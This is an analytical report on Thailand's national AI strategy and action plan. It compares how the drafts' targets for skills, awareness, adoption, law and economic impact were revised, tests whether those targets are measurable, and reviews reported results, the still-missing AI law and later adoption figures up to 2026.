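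| | October 2020 (for 2021–2027) | January 2022 (for 2022–2027) | July 2022 (for 2022–2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | A leading country in developing and applying AI | A complete and connected AI ecosystem | An effective AI ecosystem |
| Skilled people | 20% more a year, or about 700,000 in seven years | At least 30,000 more in six years | More than 30,000 in six years |
| Public awareness | At least 25% of the population | At least 600,000 people | At least 600,000 people |
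| Law | No target | One law or regulation | An AI law and regulation |
| Readiness index | Top 50 | Top 50 | Top 50 |
| Investment | AI investment up 10% a year | Digital infrastructure for AI up 10% a year | Digital infrastructure for AI up 10% a year |
| Prototypes | 100 in seven years | At least 100 in six years | At least 100 in six years |
| Economic effect | Productivity growth of at least 3% a year | At least 48 billion baht in 2027 | At least 48 billion baht by 2027 |
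| Adoption | At least 700 new AI businesses and services | At least 600 organisations using AI | At least 600 organisations using AI |
| Competitiveness | To rise (no figure) | To rise (no figure) | Up by at least 60 billion baht |

MHESI and MDES do not explain the cuts where they list the new targets, but they define each target in a table of indicators and give a baseline for most of them.

### What the numbers count

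The target for skilled people fell from 100,000 a year to 5,000, but the two figures probably count different kinds of people. NSTDA proposed adding 700,000 people in seven years through growth of 20 per cent a year, which would have required Thailand to start with about 270,000. It had far fewer specialists than that, so the first figure must have included people with fairly basic skills.

The definition in the January draft is also broad, covering training for every occupation, civil servants and the general public. But the baseline counts only the people who can build AI systems or do advanced research, about 4,900 a year out of some 35,000 computing graduates. Six years at that rate gives 29,400 people. If the target means specialists of this kind, the universities could almost reach it without the Plan. If it means everyone who needs new skills, it is very small compared with the 8.3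 million workers in occupations at high risk from AI.

The National AI Committee's figure is at least 13,500 people a year, which would make 81,000 over six years. OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, also attributes the yearly figure to the prime minister. It includes people who need only basic AI skills, which would explain why the total is so far above 30,000 if the 30,000 were all specialists. The baseline suggests they were, but the ministries' written definition does not limit the 30,000 to specialists.

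The awareness target fell by about as much as the one for skilled people, from a quarter of the population, or roughly 16 million people, to 600,000, which is less than 1 per cent. Even 600,000 may overstate the number of people reached, because the ministries count attendances, so someone who goes to three courses counts three times. NECTEC omits this detail and describes the target as 600,000 people.

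For adoption, NSTDA had wanted 700 new businesses and services built on AI. The ministries changed this to 600 organisations that use AI, whether public bodies, existing companies or new ones. Starting to use AI is much easier than founding a business on it, so the change lowered the target by more than a cut from 700 to 600 alone would have.

For the economic target, NSTDA had wanted research to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity has many causes, so isolating the effect of AI research would have been very hard. The ministries chose instead to estimate the business and social impact of that research in baht.

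MHESI and MDES start from an impact of 5.71 billion baht in 2020 and assume growth of 20 per cent a year. This gives about 20 billion baht in 2027, less than half their target of 48 billion. One way to get close to the target is to add up each year's increase over the 2020 level from 2021 to 2027, which gives about 48.5 billion. If the ministries did this, they mislabelled a seven-year total as the figure for a single year. The total would also include 2021, which they had dropped from the Plan.

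The prototype target also seems to have a figure left over from an earlier draft. The ministries put the target at about 15 a year, which is enough for 100 prototypes in seven years but only 90 in six.

NECTEC does not explain where the 60 billion baht figure for competitiveness came from or how to measure competitiveness in baht. In January the ministries had noted that nobody was collecting data on this yet. The 60 billion may overlap with the 48 billion, since both concern the benefits of using AI.

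### Three tests for the targets

A good target is measurable, has a known starting point, and is something the Plan could plausibly bring about. The baselines below come from the ministries' table of indicators.

| Target | Measurable? | Baseline in January 2022 | Could the Plan cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 people aware | Attendance yes, awareness no | 253,000 users of community digital centres, 2020–21 | Yes, by running courses |
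| One law or regulation | Yes | None, as Thailand had no AI law | Partly, as ministers and parliament decide |
| Top 50 in the index | Yes | 56th in 2019, 60th in 2020 | Partly, as other countries also move |
| Infrastructure investment up 10% a year | With difficulty, as AI's share is unclear | Forecast growth of 20.4% in 2022 for all digital infrastructure | Partly, as much of the money is private |
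| 30,000 skilled people | Only with a clearer definition | About 4,900 graduates a year | Partly, as universities already train them |
| 100 prototypes | Yes | About 144 research projects and 7 patented inventions a year | Yes, by funding research |
| 48 billion baht of impact | Only by estimate | 5.71 billion baht in 2020 | Partly |
| 600 organisations using AI | Yes | At least 80 a year in 2020 | Partly, as companies also adopt AI unprompted |
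| Greater competitiveness | No | None | Unclear |

Some of the baselines make the targets look undemanding. The ministries wanted infrastructure investment to grow by 10 per cent a year, when they already had a forecast of 20 per cent for digital infrastructure as a whole. At the baseline rate of 80 organisations a year, adoption would reach 480 in six years. The figure of 80 comes from NSTDA and has a note beside it saying that one organisation can use several AI products. NSTDA may therefore have been counting users of particular research products, perhaps its own, rather than AI use across the country.

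The target of 100 prototypes does best on the three tests, but Thailand could reach it with prototypes that nobody ever used. The index has the advantage of being scored by an outside body, Oxford Insights, which the ministries misidentify as the OECD. But the ministries planned for the group running the Plan to supply information on its progress for the survey, so part of any rise could come from better reporting.

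### The first-year results

NSTDA reported in August 2023 that 83,721 people had received AI training, nearly three times the target for the whole six years and more than the prime minister's rate would have produced by the end of 2027. They cannot all have been specialists. NSTDA does not break the number down, but it lists a self-study course on AI ethics, which would not train engineers, among the Plan's achievements.

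Later evidence also suggests that the training did little to increase the supply of specialists. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) estimates that the country is short of 80,000 AI professionals, and adds that training programmes often go unmonitored or do not match what employers need.

The index rank was the other target that NSTDA could report as beaten. Thailand had risen from 59th to 31st, well inside the top 50. The Plan's publication probably explains much of this, since Thailand had lost its score for vision because it had no strategy. Most of the projects had had little time to affect anything else. Comparisons with 2019 are less reliable, because the 2020 edition of the index replaced four headings with ten. The target is also for the end of 2027, so a rank reported in 2023 does not determine whether it is met.

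NSTDA's account of the press conference gives no figures for prototypes, organisations using AI or the economic impact of research. It describes activities instead, including an AI Governance Clinic and a poverty-mapping system that 76 provinces use. It also dates Thailand's "first AI ethics handbook" to the period since the Plan's release. Yet the two ministries record in their draft that the cabinet had acknowledged MDES's AI ethics guideline in February 2021 and approved it for use by government agencies.

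### The missing law

*Comprehensive Policy* (2026), an article by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, reports that Thailand still had no general AI law in late March 2026. The government had made two attempts at one by then. The first was a pair of drafts that went to public hearings in 2022 and 2023. ONDE's draft decree would have regulated businesses according to the risk of their AI systems, following the European Union's AI Act. A draft act from the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which works under MDES, was meant to promote innovation through sandboxes, data sharing and standards.

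ETDA later acknowledged that the drafts based on the European model needed updating to suit Thai conditions. In June 2025, MDES and ETDA opened the principles of a new law to public hearing. Under these, a central agency and the regulators of each industry would decide which uses of AI to ban or treat as high-risk, so the law would not have to list them. Companies supplying high-risk systems would have to manage the risks and report serious incidents. Those using the systems would have to have a person oversee them and notify people whose rights might be affected. A company testing a product in a sandbox in good faith would escape penalties, but could still have to pay for any damage.

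Under the principles, ETDA's existing AI Governance Centre would oversee the law, rather than a new regulator. Regulators could order companies to stop services that broke the law. The government still had to turn the principles into a bill and hold another hearing before the legislative process could begin.

Whether the target has been missed depends on how strictly one reads it. MHESI and MDES asked for at least one law, regulation or rule "related to" AI, so a binding rule for a single industry might be enough. Tilleke & Gibbins list AI guidelines from the central bank, the insurance regulator and the cybersecurity agency, though some guidelines of this kind are not legally binding. An existing decree on digital platforms also requires some platforms to disclose how their algorithms rank content. The government could perhaps count that decree, but most readers of NECTEC's summary would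 not think of it as an AI law.

UNESCO points out that Thailand's data protection law gives people no right to object to automated decisions about them. Procurement law also does not require ethical or human-rights checks on AI systems for public services. In January 2022 the ministries proposed that state AI projects with a budget of a million baht or more should spend 1 per cent of it on studying the ethical and social effects. This was similar to such a check, but it was not one of the nine targets.

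### Adoption and investment by 2026

AI use has grown far beyond the Plan's targets. In November 2026, 53.7 per cent of Thai organisations were using AI, up from 17.8 per cent in 2024, according to NECTEC figures reported by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Thailand expects AI industry to reach 12.2 bln USD by 2030* (2026). Xinhua does not give the size of the survey or explain what counted as use, but half of all organisations in a country of Thailand's size would be many times the target of 600.

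The Plan is unlikely to be the main cause. The chatbots that brought AI into ordinary offices came out after the cabinet approved the Plan, and they spread quickly in countries with quite different policies. The Plan may have helped through training and the government cloud, but the adoption figures cannot separate that effect from the worldwide trend.

Investment and industry figures also do not show whether Thailand has met its target of 48 billion baht, which concerns the benefits of AI research. According to UNESCO, companies applied to invest 240 billion baht in data centres and cloud services in Thailand in 2024. BDE, formerly known as ONDE, estimates the Thai AI industry at 187 billion baht in 2026, up from 162 billion in 2025, and attributes the growth to exports of AI hardware, foreign investment in data centres and government policy. Its estimate covers activity across the whole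 industry, about 72 per cent of it hardware and infrastructure, rather than the benefits of research.

### The larger goals of May 2025

In May 2025 the government announced much higher training targets. It wanted 10 million AI users, 90,000 AI professionals and 50,000 AI developers within two years, according to *Thailand outlines ambitious AI strategy to become regional hub* (2025) in the Thai newspaper The Nation. Professionals and developers together come to 70,000 a year, 14 times the rate in the 2022 target. The digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, also expected at least 500 billion baht of public and private investment in infrastructure.

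The deadline falls in 2027, within the Plan's period, so the National AI Committee had in effect replaced the target of 30,000 before it expired. The new goals also fix a fault in the old target by counting users, professionals and developers separately. Ten million users would be about 15 per cent of the population, which is closer to the October 2020 draft than to the approved Plan. The aim of becoming a regional hub also resembles the earlier aim of being a "leading country", which the drafters had dropped.

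### Who did the counting

Most of the evidence on results comes from the agencies that wrote or ran the Plan. NSTDA announced the first-year results, and NECTEC produced the adoption figures that BDE published. Even UNESCO's assessment was only partly external, because NSTDA and NECTEC led the work in Thailand, including data collection, while the Thailand Development Research Institute helped with the policy analysis and recommendations. UNESCO puts the share of firms using AI at 18 per cent, which is so close to NECTEC's 17.8 per cent for 2024 that both probably come from the same survey.

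The assessment did draw on a wider group than the drafters had consulted in October 2020, with interviews and surveys at more than 30 institutions, including civil society organisations. UNESCO criticises the lack of a mechanism for assessing the Plan, which needs an evaluation before it moves from one phase to the next. The annual report gives only a general overview of achievements, without analysing limitations or implementation problems in detail. UNESCO also finds that the National AI Committee has too few private-sector members. These criticisms have some credibility because NSTDA and NECTEC had little reason to invite them.

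UNESCO recommends a proper system for monitoring and evaluating the strategy. The nearest thing to an official reply is the preface by Supachai Pathumnakul, the permanent secretary of MHESI. He welcomes the assessment as a way to find gaps and hopes it will be a starting point for ethical governance of AI, but he does not respond to the criticism of the annual report or of the committee's membership.
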